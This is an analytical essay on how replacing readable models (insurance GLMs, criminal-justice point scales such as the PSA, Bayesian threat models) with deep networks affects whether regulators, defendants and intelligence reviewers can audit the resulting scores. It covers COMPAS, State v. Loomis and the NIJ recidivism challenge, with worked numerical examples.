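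In the flexible version, training also sets a, b and c, which changes the factors. If b were 0.9, for example, each factor would be raised to the power 0.9, and the 1.80 for young drivers would become 1.70. The filed table would then no longer show the factors in use.

For claim frequency, a flexible network that corrected boosted trees had the lowest deviance on all four data sets. On a single test set from each country, it was significantly more accurate than every other model on the Australian and French data. On the Belgian data, it was significantly more accurate than every model except the flexible network that corrected a GLM, and on the Norwegian data it was not significantly more accurate than the GLM. Correcting the GLM with a flexible network significantly improved its accuracy in Australia and Belgium, but the fixed correction did not.

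The design that was most often the most accurate is also harder to read, because it starts from boosted trees and even its starting price has no factor table. A design that starts from a GLM keeps the table, but its network receives the same inputs and can undo any factor in it. If the network multiplied every city driver's predicted claims by 0.8, the city factor of 1.30 would in effect be 1.04.

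An insurer could limit this by capping the correction. If the multiplier always lies between 0.9 and 1.1, moving the same driver to the city multiplies the expected claims by at least 1.30 × 0.9 / 1.1, or 1.06. The regulator would then know, without understanding the network, that moving to the city always raises a driver's expected claims, as the filed table implies. But the network could still reverse the effect of a factor smaller than 1.22, and a tight cap would probably reduce the added accuracy.

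A small gain in predictive accuracy can be worth more to an insurer than the change in deviance suggests. If a rival can tell which of the customers priced at $956 really cost $800, it can offer them a lower price and leave the first insurer with the more expensive ones. Insurers therefore have a reason to match their competitors' models even if better prediction doesn't reduce the total number of accidents.

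### Turning a network back into a tariff

Holvoet and colleagues also show how an insurer can draw on a network while still pricing with a GLM. They fit a new GLM to imitate the network's predictions, choosing bins that capture the effects the network has learned. The result is an ordinary tariff table. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, this GLM sets the price, so a mismatch with the network reduces accuracy but does not mislead the regulator. The reviewer can check the table against actual claims and ignore the network.

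Another approach is to design the network so that an insurer can print it as a table. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025) do this in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*. Their model extends the neural additive model, familiar from credit scoring, with a small network for each pair of inputs it uses, so no effect can involve more than two inputs.

They define an interpretable pricing model as one that shows exactly how each input affects the prediction and which inputs interact, ranks the inputs by importance, and leaves out those that matter little. Insurers also need smooth curves, so that prices don't jump between neighbouring ages, and they need some effects to only rise or only fall as an input increases. The design imposes these requirements partly through its structure and partly through penalties during training, and the insurer chooses how much weight to give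 the penalties relative to accuracy.

On both synthetic and real insurance data, the model predicted better in most cases than the other methods tested, including classical actuarial models and leading machine learning methods. This is encouraging because it suggests that a network can keep much of its advantage without mixing inputs freely. In some cases, however, an insurer would still give up accuracy, and the evidence comes from the model's own designers.

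If a network is built only from the effects of single inputs and pairs of inputs, a rate reviewer can compare those effects with the insurer's reasons for them, as with a GLM. The insurer can file the age curve as 73 factors, one for each age from 18 to 90, and each pairwise effect as a two-way table. Nine inputs form 36 pairs, so there could be up to 45 tables. That could be too many to review easily, so it is important to leave out weak effects. The model also lacks the usual standard errors, so the insurer would have to refit it on many resampled data sets to show how certain each factor is.

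### Should regulators count a GLM as AI?

From March to September 2026, 12 states, including California, Colorado, Florida and Pennsylvania, tested a set of questionnaires for insurers about AI, now called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Some states used it in examinations they had already planned, and others sent it separately, according to NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). Trade groups had heavily criticised the project before it began, as Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*.

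One dispute was whether the draft should cover GLMs. The argument for leaving them out is that insurers have used them for decades and regulators already review them in rate filings. Counting every GLM as AI could also make it harder to pick out the systems that regulators know least about. In November 2025, after comments from insurers' associations and others, regulators removed the definition of a GLM from the draft, according to a summary by NAIC (2025). The following June, the mutual insurers' association was still asking whether predictive or rule-based models were in scope, according to minutes from NAIC (2026).

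The pilot's main result so far is a revised draft, version 5.0, which regulators introduced at the end of August. It restores the definition and describes GLMs as a machine learning technique that can cause unfair discrimination and needs effective governance like the others. In September, Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* described this as broadening the project. The regulators planned two more drafts and a decision on adoption at their November national meeting.

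The draft also gives the industry part of what it wanted by having insurers count their GLMs in a separate column. If an insurer uses only GLMs, the regulator can end the inquiry there. This seems a sensible compromise. A badly chosen input can make a GLM's prices unfair, but a state that has already reviewed the model factor by factor gains little from a second questionnaire.

The categories are less useful for finding deep networks. The other two columns are for generative or agentic AI and for "Other AI/ML Models", and boosted trees and deep networks both go under "Other AI/ML Models". The more detailed form for high-risk models has the same three types. The draft's glossary defines neural networks, but a regulator who wants to know whether an insurer prices with one has to ask separately.

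The Supplement also requests different evidence than a rate filing does. Its questions cover when the insurer last tested a model, how it validated the model before use, what the model's limits are, and whether the insurer can modify a model it bought. These questions suit any type of model, but the answers are mostly the insurer's own account of its controls, and they don't let the regulator recompute a price. Because the answers are confidential, they don't help a customer contest a price either.

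California's insurance department has separately asked insurers how they use and govern AI, with answers due on 30 December 2026, and has planned a public workshop for 15 December, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). The department will use the results to decide whether it needs new safeguards or guidance.

### Colorado and Europe

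Colorado has gone further by making insurers responsible for the results of their models. A 2021 state law bars them from using outside consumer data, such as credit scores and shopping habits, or models that use such data, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability or certain other characteristics. As under the effects test that the CFPB has dropped for lending, the insurer doesn't have to intend the harm, but the harm must exceed what the data or model's link to insurance costs justifies.

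Colorado's regulator applied governance and documentation rules to life insurers in 2023 and extended them to car and health insurers in 2025. The rules require insurers to test their models for unfair discrimination and document the results. A more detailed 2023 draft rule for life insurers would have required them to estimate applicants' race from names and addresses and investigate further if approval rates differed by at least five percentage points between racial groups.

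Such a test works for any type of model, but when it finds a gap, the cause is easier to locate in a GLM. The insurer can see which factors differ most between the groups and refit the model without one of them. Removing an input from a network may not help, because the network can build a proxy for it from the remaining inputs.

European supervisors have less of this kind of auditability to lose. EU law generally forbids governments to require advance approval of non-life insurance prices, so most supervisors never received American-style filings. In August 2025 the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) issued an opinion on AI governance to national supervisors. It explains how existing insurance law applies to AI uses that the AI Act does not class as high-risk, such as car insurance pricing. The Act does class the pricing of individual life and health insurance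 as high-risk, but its requirements for high-risk uses don't apply until December 2027.

EIOPA expects insurers to keep records, treat customers fairly, oversee their systems and explain results in a way that suits the audience. Its expectations rise with the stakes, but it doesn't prescribe a type of model. A European insurer could therefore price car insurance with a deep network if it could justify its controls, while an American insurer might first have to persuade reviewers who expect a table of factors.

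### Reserving and claims

Insurers also use models to estimate how much they still owe on past accidents. The classical method, the chain ladder, is even simpler than a GLM. Suppose an insurer has paid $10 million on last year's accidents, and in the past total payments grew by a factor of 1.5 in the second year and 1.2 in the third, then stopped growing. The estimated final cost is $18 million, so the insurer sets aside $8 million.

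A network might improve this estimate by using details of individual claims. The loss of auditability would be less serious than in pricing, because the result is a total rather than a price for a particular person. An auditor can compare the network's total with the chain ladder's and ask about a large difference, and later payments eventually show which was closer. But some injury claims take many years to settle, and by then a reserve that was too small may have threatened the insurer's ability to pay.

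In claims handling, deep networks often have no classical model to replace. A GLM can't assess a photograph of a dented door, so the network has to be compared with a human adjuster, who could give reasons when asked. Insurers don't normally file claims models as they do rates, so a regulator may first learn of one from a complaint or an examination. A wrong result also affects someone who has already had a loss and is waiting for money.

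### What insurers use

Holvoet et al. and Laub et al. report that GLMs are still the industry standard for pricing. Deep learning has been slow to become a main pricing method, which Laub et al. attribute to its reputation as a black box. There is little public evidence of what individual insurers use. In August 2026, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, told the NAIC group that companies typically say they don't use AI for underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms), or that they monitor it if they do.

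These answers came mostly from conversations, and Imsirovic had seen little written documentation for them. They also depend on what a company counts as AI, since an insurer with dozens of GLMs could truthfully give the same answer under one definition but not another. Imsirovic says AI helps claims adjusters by summarising files. Agents that act on their own are mostly in early trials, usually in low-stakes roles such as answering common questions.

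When insurers use AI in underwriting, they usually use it to turn documents and other unstructured material into data. This may be the most common way deep networks affect prices, and it leaves the GLM in place. Suppose a home insurer charges 1.25 times as much for a roof in poor condition, and a network judges the roof from an aerial photograph. A reviewer can check the 1.25 against past claims as easily as any other factor. But if the network has mistaken a shadow for damage, the error is in the input, and the reviewer won't find it in the factor table. The NAIC draft asks insurers to list aerial imagery and its source, so a regulator would at least know where to look. If the insurer told the homeowner that the roof had raised the price, the homeowner could show that it was undamaged with their own photograph.

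## Did courts and parole boards lose auditability to deep networks or to secrecy?

American insurers usually have to show a regulator their pricing formula, but a company can sell courts a risk score and keep the formula secret. Judges, parole boards and probation departments use these scores to help decide whom to release and how closely to supervise them. When defendants can't check their scores, the main reason so far has been secrecy. COMPAS, the tool at the centre of the best-known dispute, is a weighted sum that anyone could compute with a calculator if its owner published the weights.

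### A score that a defendant can check

Many courts use point scales. One of the most common is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures created for decisions about release before trial. It has a published table for each outcome it predicts. For new criminal activity, the points are:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | 2 |
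| Another charge pending at the time of the alleged offence | 3 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 |
| Earlier violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for two or more |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | 2 |

The total runs from 0 to 13, and a second table converts it to a scale from 1 to 6. A hypothetical defendant who is 21 and has a pending charge, one misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date gets 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7 points, which converts to a 5. If the missed date was actually three years ago, the total is 6 and the score falls to 4. A defence lawyer can show this in court within a minute. The lawyer can also dispute the rule itself, for example because the most heavily weighted factor is a charge that no court has yet decided.

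A point scale also helps a judge who knows something that isn't in the table. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) notes that every factor is on the same scale, so the judge can see how much each one counts and weigh the extra fact against it.

Using a simple scoring system doesn't prevent mistakes. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) describes a California case in which someone entered far too short a criminal history into such a system. The court released the defendant, who murdered a bystander before the trial. Anyone with the file and the scoring table could have found the error, but nobody caught it before the defendant was released.

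### COMPAS is secret, not deep

Northpointe, now called equivant, built COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) from sociological research rather than machine learning. The documentation outlines the formula. For violent reoffending, the raw score is a weighted sum of the person's age, age at first arrest and three subscales covering past violence, past noncompliance (such as breaking the terms of probation), and education and work. The software then compares the raw score with those of a local population and reports a number from 1 to 10.

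Northpointe has kept secret the weights and how each subscale combines its questionnaire items. Outsiders disagree about the number of inputs. Critics often cite 137, the number of items COMPAS collects. But according to the documentation that Rudin and colleagues tabulate, each of the two reoffending scores uses only 26 items and the two ages. In 2018, the company said its risk score had six inputs and that most of the questionnaire served to identify needs, such as treatment.

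The usual defence of this secrecy is that companies won't invest in research if competitors can copy the results. Rudin and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably want such protection, but say academics have already built free models that predict at least as well.

### What the court required in *State v. Loomis*

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The trial judge mentioned Loomis's high COMPAS risk scores when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing that using COMPAS's secret formula violated his right to due process because he couldn't challenge its scientific validity.

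The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in July 2016. It reasoned that Loomis could check the questionnaire answers and public records behind the scores, and that the trial judge had other sufficient reasons for the sentence. But it barred judges from using a COMPAS score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score also can't be the deciding factor in whether someone can be safely supervised in the community, and judges must give independent reasons for the sentence.

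The court also required any presentence report that includes COMPAS scores to carry written warnings to the judge that the vendor had not disclosed how it weighs the factors, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, that some studies had raised concerns about minority offenders' scores, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

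The court did not require the company to disclose the weights. The warnings may make a judge more cautious, but they don't help anyone find a mistake. The case of Glenn Rodríguez, whom a parole board refused to release, shows the weakness in the court's reasoning. According to Rudin and colleagues, Rodríguez found a wrong entry on his COMPAS form after the refusal, but couldn't get the decision changed without showing that the error had affected his score. Checking the answers is much less useful if nobody outside the company can calculate how a correction would change the score.

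### How outsiders misread the hidden formula

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants, based on scores and later arrests from Broward County, Florida. Among people who were not arrested again within two years, 44.9% of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23.5% of white defendants.

Northpointe replied that a score meant about the same thing for Black and white defendants. Among those with medium or high scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. ProPublica stood by its conclusion because, among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were still more likely to have received a medium or high score.

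Both sets of figures can be right. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in one group reoffend and 300 of 1,000 in another. In each group, a score flags 60% of those who reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. It then flags 500 people in the first group, 200 of whom don't reoffend, and 300 in the second, 120 of whom don't. So it wrongly flags 40% of the first group's 500 non-reoffenders but only 17% of the second group's 700. If two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally can't equalise all these measures, whether it comes from a point scale or a network. Rudin and colleagues found that a model that uses only age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

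ProPublica also ran a logistic regression to separate race from other influences on the score. It reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of similar age, sex and criminal record who reoffended at the same rate. Rudin and colleagues dispute this analysis most directly, using their reconstruction of part of the formula.

According to the documentation, age and age at first arrest are the only inputs that can lower a score, so people with no earlier record should have the lowest possible score for their age. If the formula is linear in age, as the documentation states, these lowest scores should lie on a straight line, but they lie on a curve. The lowest general score falls by about 0.056 a year up to the age of 33, by 0.032 a year up to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. The lowest violence score falls faster at first, by 0.205 a year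 until about 22.

Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from everyone's score and tried to predict the remainder. Adding race to a boosted-tree model reduced its typical error only from 0.520 to 0.506. After accounting for age and criminal history, they conclude that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most. Black defendants in Broward County tended to be younger, so a regression that handles age badly can attribute part of the effect of youth to race.

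ProPublica's published code sorts defendants into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), so Rudin and colleagues are not quite right to fault it for assuming a straight-line effect of age. The bands reduce the problem but don't remove it. On the reconstructed violence curve, an 18-year-old scores about 0.92 higher than a 24-year-old in the same band, more than twice the difference between a 45-year-old and a 60-year-old.

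The reconstruction is incomplete because Rudin and colleagues had only 15 of the 40 questionnaire items behind the two scores, and none of those on work, education or substance abuse. After they removed the effect of age, criminal history explained surprisingly little of the remaining variation in the scores. COMPAS might therefore depend heavily on the missing answers. Some of these are close proxies for poverty, such as how hard a person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. The researchers also found people with long criminal records and very low scores, including one with the lowest possible score despite a history of cocaine trafficking and aggravated battery. They suspect that some inputs were wrong or missing, but only the company could confirm this.

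ProPublica's finding about false alarms still holds, because it depends only on scores and later arrests. The dispute over how race enters the formula would have been short if the formula had been public.

### Do networks predict reoffending better?

Researchers have compared neural networks with older methods for decades. *Predicting Criminal Recidivism* (1996) tested both on records of 3,508 people released from federal prisons and followed for two years. The networks were no more accurate than conventional statistical models.

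Twenty years later, Zeng and colleagues tested whether a very short point scale could compete with modern machine learning. Their data covered 33,796 prisoners whom 15 states released in 1994, with 48 yes-or-no inputs and six outcomes, from any new arrest to an arrest for a killing. Their method assigns small whole-number points to a few factors, aiming for as few errors as possible. For many of the outcomes, the scales were as accurate as the best black-box models. Ordinary decision trees, which are also readable, were less accurate.

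COMPAS is only slightly more accurate than a single number from the criminal record. *Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?* (Chouldechova and G'Sell, 2017) compared it with a count of earlier offences for 6,150 defendants in Broward County. COMPAS had an AUC of 0.70 and the count 0.67. With cut-offs that put similar shares of people in the high-risk group, COMPAS was right 66% of the time and the count 64%, but they disagreed about 32% of defendants. Among young men, the racial gap in false alarms was large for COMPAS and close to zero for the count. A court that chose between them on accuracy alone would miss this difference in who is wrongly classed as high-risk.

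Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer interpretable methods on data from Broward County and Kentucky. Across six kinds of reoffending and two time spans, no black-box model was significantly better than the interpretable ones. The interpretable models also generally beat COMPAS and the PSA. Models trained in one place did worse in the other, so a county might gain more from refitting a simple model to its own records than from buying a complicated one.

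The black boxes in these later studies were mostly boosted trees, random forests and similar methods. For deep networks, the largest open test is the 2021 forecasting challenge held by the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency. Teams received the records of about 18,000 people on parole in Georgia and had to forecast new arrests for another 7,807 people in each of the three years after release. The agency ranked the forecasts by Brier score, where lower is better. The table gives third-year scores from the National Institute of Justice's *Recidivism Forecasting Challenge Results* and from *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge* by White, Applegarth and colleagues (2022).

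| Forecast for the third year | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for everyone | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Best forecast from race, sex and age alone | 0.128 | 0.162 |
| Team Sherrill's deep network | 0.116 | No prize |
| Best entry | 0.114 | 0.146 |
| Student's neural network | 0.267 | 0.308 |

Team Sherrill's network came first among the small teams for women, but two large teams did slightly better. By the third year only a few hundred women remained in the test data, so a gap of 0.002 means little.

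The student's network did worse than giving everyone a 50% chance. A forecast that nobody would have a new arrest would have scored about 0.15 for women and 0.21 for men. *Skynet is Alive and Well* reports that the student, Hanson, had tuned the network to get as many yes-or-no answers right as possible, and that it got 68% right in Hanson's own tests. A court that saw only the 68% might have thought the network was usable.

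*A Synthesis of the 2021 NIJ Forecasting Challenge Winning Reports* (White, Rief and colleagues, 2025) reviews the 25 winning reports from outside the student category. Seventeen teams had used tree-based methods, ten neural networks and seven regression, often in combination. The review found no practical difference between the winning scores and advised agencies to prefer simpler, transparent models. *An Open Source Replication of a Winning Recidivism Prediction Model* (2025), by a team that won with boosted trees, likewise reports that many different models predicted about equally well.

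"No practical difference" is a little too strong, because in the second year the best large team's error for men was 8.5% below the fourth-placed small team's. So many teams blended methods that the results can't show how much networks contributed, but they do show that a team could win a prize without a network.

Most scores from the second and third years are probably better than a parole officer could achieve, because the agency gave teams information an officer would not yet have. It included figures averaged over the whole period of supervision, such as the share of days a person had worked. Some of that period came after the date of the forecast, when a person might have lost their job because of a new arrest.

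### The case for complex methods

The criminologists Berk and Bleich argued in 2013 that machine learning can forecast crime substantially better than regression. As in credit scoring, the argument is strongest where risk depends on complicated interactions. The same year, Tollenaar and van der Heijden concluded that modern methods had no real advantage over logistic regression on well-prepared data. Zeng and colleagues consider the question too broad, since the best method can depend on how many false alarms a court will accept to catch one more reoffender.

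Berk's strongest practical example is a domestic violence study of over 28,000 arraignments, summarised in the Living Library's *Forecasting Domestic Violence*. Berk and two colleagues estimated that machine learning forecasts could cut the share of released people with a new domestic violence arrest nearly in half. The estimate compares the forecasts with magistrates' existing decisions, so it supports using a model but doesn't show that the model needs to be complex. Part of the reduction would also come from holding people who would never have reoffended.

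A more flexible method might help most in predicting violent crime, because it is rare and simple tools miss many cases. DeMichele and colleagues tested four feed-forward neural networks on people released before trial in a large county in the southeastern United States. The best network identified 57% of those who were later arrested for a violent crime. The improvement came from giving the rare violent cases more weight in training and from adjusting the threshold, both of which can also be done with logistic regression.

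Even so, most of the flags would be false alarms. In a hypothetical county, 300 of 10,000 released people are later arrested for a violent offense, and a network flags 171 of them. If it also flags 20% of everyone else, it wrongly flags 1,940 people, or about 11 of every 12 it flags. DeMichele and colleagues themselves warn that detention would prevent some violence but would also hold many people unnecessarily.

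The wider research on violence is not yet strong enough to justify adopting such models. *Machine learning for violence prediction*, a July 2026 review by Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues, covers 40 black-box models from 38 studies, including nine models based on neural networks. The AUCs ranged from 0.50, no better than chance, to 0.98. But 82% of the studies had a high risk of bias, and only three tested a model on people from another place or period. Half of the models had fewer than ten violent cases per variable, which makes it easy to mistake noise for a pattern. The reviewers still see a role for machine learning where data are very complex or change over time.

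### Why the ceiling is low

An AUC of 0.70 means that in 30 of every 100 pairs of one reoffender and one non-reoffender, the score rates the non-reoffender as the higher risk. More elaborate methods have barely improved this figure because the records leave out much of what affects reoffending. The 1996 study concluded that its variables contained too little information to identify who would reoffend, although they were better at identifying who would not. Zeng and colleagues' data had no employment history or record of family visits, and almost nothing on education. Much of what leads to a new offence also happens after release, when the score is already on file.

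Better information may therefore help more than a better method. In the 2021 challenge, seven of the eight teams that listed their main variables for the second year put employment during supervision among the top five. But someone has to collect such data, and each new entry adds to what a defendant may need to check.

The outcome data is flawed too, because most studies count new arrests, which miss crimes that police never solve and include people who did nothing wrong. Suppose half the people released to each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, but police arrest 40% of the reoffenders in one and 20% in the other. A perfect model of arrests would give people in the first neighbourhood a risk of 20% and people in the second a risk of 10%, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. A network that found this pattern would look more accurate than a point scale that missed it, but would be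 less fair.

Wang and colleagues partly avoided the problem in Kentucky by counting only charges that led to a conviction. The severity of the offence also matters. *How Much Risk, and Risk of What?* (2026), a study of over 15,000 felony defendants released before trial in New Mexico, points out that many studies count a petty misdemeanour and a serious felony as the same outcome. A judge who reads "high risk" may therefore think a serious felony is likely.

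### What is in use, and what a defendant would lose

None of the studies described here reports a court or parole board that scores people with a deep network. Most American jurisdictions still use point scales or other weighted sums. Wang and colleagues list Florida, Michigan and Wisconsin among the states that use COMPAS, and New Jersey, Arizona and Kentucky among those that use the PSA, though such lists go out of date. Most documented examples of machine learning are random forests. Philadelphia's probation department began using one in 2009 to decide how closely to supervise people, and Pennsylvania's parole board later gave its members forecasts of the same kind. Police in Durham, England, used a random forest to help decide which suspects could avoid prosecution, but have since dropped it.

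If one did, the loss would depend on what the network replaced and whether the court published it.

| What a defendant may want to do | Published point scale | Secret formula, such as COMPAS | Published network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the recorded answers | Yes | Yes, with a copy of the form | Yes |
| Find out whether an error changed the score | Add up the points again | Persuade the vendor to recalculate | Run the network again |
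| Dispute the weight of a factor | Read it in the table | Reconstruct it from other people's scores | Hire an expert to test the network |

Rodríguez would have been better off with a published network than with the secret formula, because anyone could have entered the corrected answer and compared the two scores. A defendant in New Jersey, where the PSA's points are public, would be worse off with the network. A lawyer there can now demonstrate a scoring error from one page, but with a network would need a computer and an expert witness, whom few public defenders can afford.

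Retraining would also give defendants grounds for dispute, especially those close to the threshold. Debus-Sherrill and Sherrill (2021) warn in *Predicting Recidivism with Neural Network Models*, their report on Team Sherrill's network, that retraining could reverse a person's classification. They also couldn't say which variables had mattered, and they suggest that a simpler model may be preferable unless a network is clearly more accurate or fairer.

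## What changes when intelligence agencies move from graph models to deep networks?

Intelligence agencies also assess individuals, but the people they suspect seldom learn that a score exists. Much of the data concerns connections, such as who phones, pays or meets whom, so analysts have long used graph models, in which points represent people or events and lines represent the links between them. Agencies publish very little about which models they apply to people or how well those models work, so a comparison with deep networks has to rely mainly on published research.

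Classical graph models include two kinds of factorization. A Bayesian network splits a probability into small tables that an analyst can read, while matrix factorization reduces a table of links to short lists of numbers that nobody can read in the same way.

### A probability in separate tables

In a Bayesian network, each variable has a table of probabilities that depends only on its "parents", the variables with arrows leading to it. In an invented example, preparing an attack makes a suspect more likely to look for a vehicle, and looking for a vehicle makes visits to car-rental websites more likely. The probability of any combination of the three is

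P(preparing, vehicle, visits) = P(preparing) × P(vehicle | preparing) × P(visits | vehicle)

where the bar means "given". Suppose analysts start with a 1% probability that the suspect is preparing an attack. People who are preparing look for a vehicle with a probability of 70%, and others with a probability of 10%. People who want a vehicle visit such sites with a probability of 90%, and others with a probability of 5%. The visits then have a probability of 64.5% if the suspect is preparing and 13.5% if not. Once analysts see them, the probability of preparation rises from 1% to 4.6%.

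A colleague might object that 30% of people the suspect's age are looking for a car, not 10%. Changing that entry lowers the result to 2.1%. If the starting figure were 5% instead of 1%, the result would be 20%. A reviewer can see that the result depends heavily on a number based on someone's judgement, and can ask for the reasons.

The best public example of such a system comes from the University of Warwick. Shenvi, Bunnin and Smith, in *A Bayesian decision support system for counteracting activities of terrorist groups*, describe a tool for analysts who monitor small groups of suspects. It has three levels for each suspect. The top level is the person's threat state, which can be active, training, preparing, mobilised or neutral. Below it are tasks, such as getting a vehicle or learning to use a gun. At the bottom are the data, such as a car rental or a visit to a shooting range. The data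 can change the threat state only by changing the probabilities of the tasks, so an analyst can follow each inference upwards. (Strictly, the top level is a chain event graph, a relative of the Bayesian network that also tracks how long someone stays in a state.)

A second part of the model estimates how much each pair of suspects communicates. Analysts choose a starting estimate, and the model updates it every week with a formula simple enough to calculate by hand. For two suspects with weak known ties, the starting values are 1 and 2, and the estimate is their ratio, 0.5. The model first multiplies both values by 0.9512, which halves the weight of old information about every 14 weeks. It then adds the hours of calls to the first value and the reliability of the source to the second. If analysts observe three hours of calls from a source with a reliability of 1, the values become 3.95 and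 2.90, and the estimate rises to 1.36.

A reviewer can also find weaknesses by reading the formulas. The model treats its sources of information as independent. If two sources both recorded the same three hours of calls, it would count those hours twice and the estimate would be 1.78. One measure of a group's threat multiplies the probabilities that each pair communicates enough to carry out an attack, so large groups look less cohesive simply because they have more pairs. If every probability is 90%, the measure is 0.53 for four people, who form six pairs, but 0.009 for ten people, who form 45.

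Shenvi and colleagues illustrate the system with four fictional suspects over ten weeks. Phone calls gradually reveal ties between all of them, one suspect visits bomb-making websites, and another visits possible test sites. The system combines four measures of the group's threat into several warning indicators. With an alarm threshold of 0.2, the indicator that uses all four measures triggers an alarm in week 7, while one that ignores the two lowest measures triggers an alarm in week 3. The choice of indicator therefore shifts the alarm by four weeks, and anyone with access to the system can see who made that choice.

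Content such as the text of messages mostly enters the model when analysts choose its starting values or override its intermediate results. An auditor would therefore need a log of these judgements as well as the formulas.

### Links as products of vectors

Matrix factorization starts from a table with a row and a column for every person, and a 1 wherever two people are known to be in contact. It gives each person a short list of numbers, called a vector, and predicts whether two people are linked by multiplying their vectors entry by entry and adding the results. Fitting the model means choosing vectors that bring these sums as close as possible to the table's entries. A high sum for a pair with no known contact suggests a hidden link.

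Suppose person A has the vector (0.8, 0.4) and person C has (0.4, 0.8). Their score is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.64. Rotating everyone's vector by 90 degrees changes A to (−0.4, 0.8) and C to (−0.8, 0.4), but their score is still 0.64, and every other score also stays the same. An analyst therefore can't use the data to determine what the first number means, such as whether it measures involvement in fundraising.

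Matrix factorization is popular because it is compact. A thousand people form 499,500 pairs, but the model can score them all using only 10,000 numbers, ten for each person. When two people get a high score, an analyst can list the contacts they share. Those contacts may well be why the score is high, but this is an explanation after the fact, and the score may have come from something else. An agency that replaces matrix factorization with a deep network therefore loses much less auditability than one that replaces a Bayesian network.

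### Message passing between four people

A graph neural network also gives each person a vector, initially based on that person's own records. In each round of "message passing", it calculates a new vector for each person from their current vector and those of their direct contacts. After three rounds, a person's vector reflects the records of people up to three links away.

Take four people in a chain, where A knows B, B knows C, and C knows D. Each has a single number from their file, such as a count of suspicious transactions. In this invented network, the rule for every round is

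new value = max(0, 0.5 × own value + 0.5 × sum of contacts' values − 1)

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the files | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After round 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| After round 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| After round 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 0.75 |

Suppose A's 8 is a clerical error and should be 2. Correcting it lowers D's final score from 0.75 to 0, although D has never met A and D's own file contains no errors.

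The size of the effect is also hard to state. A's first two transactions add nothing to D's score because the rule replaces negative values with zero, and each transaction after that adds 0.125. That threshold depends on everyone else's records, so if D had four transactions instead of two, A's first two would also count.

With four people, an auditor can still trace every step. But if each person has 20 contacts, up to 7,620 other people can affect one score after three rounds. A real network also passes vectors instead of single numbers. With 64 entries per person, three rounds of this kind use 24,768 learned weights. An auditor could delete each of the 7,620 people in turn and recompute the score, but as with credit models, changing one input at a time can miss joint effects.

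If an agency discovers that it had no right to hold A's record, training can also make the record harder to remove. In the Warwick model, analysts can delete it and recompute the result. In a graph neural network, the record may also have influenced the weights used to score everyone else, so the agency may have to retrain the network.

Graph neural networks improve on matrix factorization because they can use facts about people as well as links, and can score someone new without refitting everyone's vectors. George Mason University's *Exploring Graph Neural Networks for Attributed Multilayer Criminal Network Analysis* describes a project for the US Department of Homeland Security that aims to use them on networks with several kinds of link at once. The project also aims to transfer what a model learns from one criminal network to another, to make up for noisy and incomplete data. A suspect's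 score could then depend partly on the behaviour of people in an unrelated case.

### What analysts have to show

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American agencies, sets standards for the reports that analysts send to policymakers. McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, traces them to a law that Congress passed after a faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), contains nine standards of tradecraft. Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, sets out how analysts must cite their sources. A graph model like Warwick's can supply much of what they need, but a network score can supply much less:

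| Requirement | Warwick-type model | Network score |
|---|---|---|
| Cite the sources behind each judgement | List the data for each task | Cite the model and its inputs, possibly thousands of records |
| State the likelihood | Probability of each threat state | Only if the score is a calibrated probability |
| Explain the uncertainty | Vary the starting values and tables | Retrain and compare, but the cause may stay unclear |
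| Separate evidence from assumptions and judgements | Data, tables and starting values are separate | Training mixes them in the weights |
| Assess alternatives | Compare threat states, or change a table | Rerun with different records, which gives another score but no rival explanation |
| Explain a change of judgement | Point to new data or a new setting | Compare inputs, and versions if the agency has retrained the model |

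Sourcing is the hardest requirement to meet with a deep network. Analysts must cite a source whenever a judgement depends on it, and under Directive 206 a source is any data that contributes to or affects the basis for the analysis. Taken literally, this would include the records of all 7,620 people in the example. But the directive also instructs analysts to avoid exhaustive lists, so they would probably cite the system and the most important records. To choose those records, they would need an explanation method, which would have the same problems as in credit scoring.

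For sources that change or disappear, Directive 206 also requires the agency to keep a record for at least a year, and sometimes for up to five. A graph of phone contacts changes daily, so an agency that applied this rule to a network score should save the graph and model version that produced it, or nobody could reproduce the score later.

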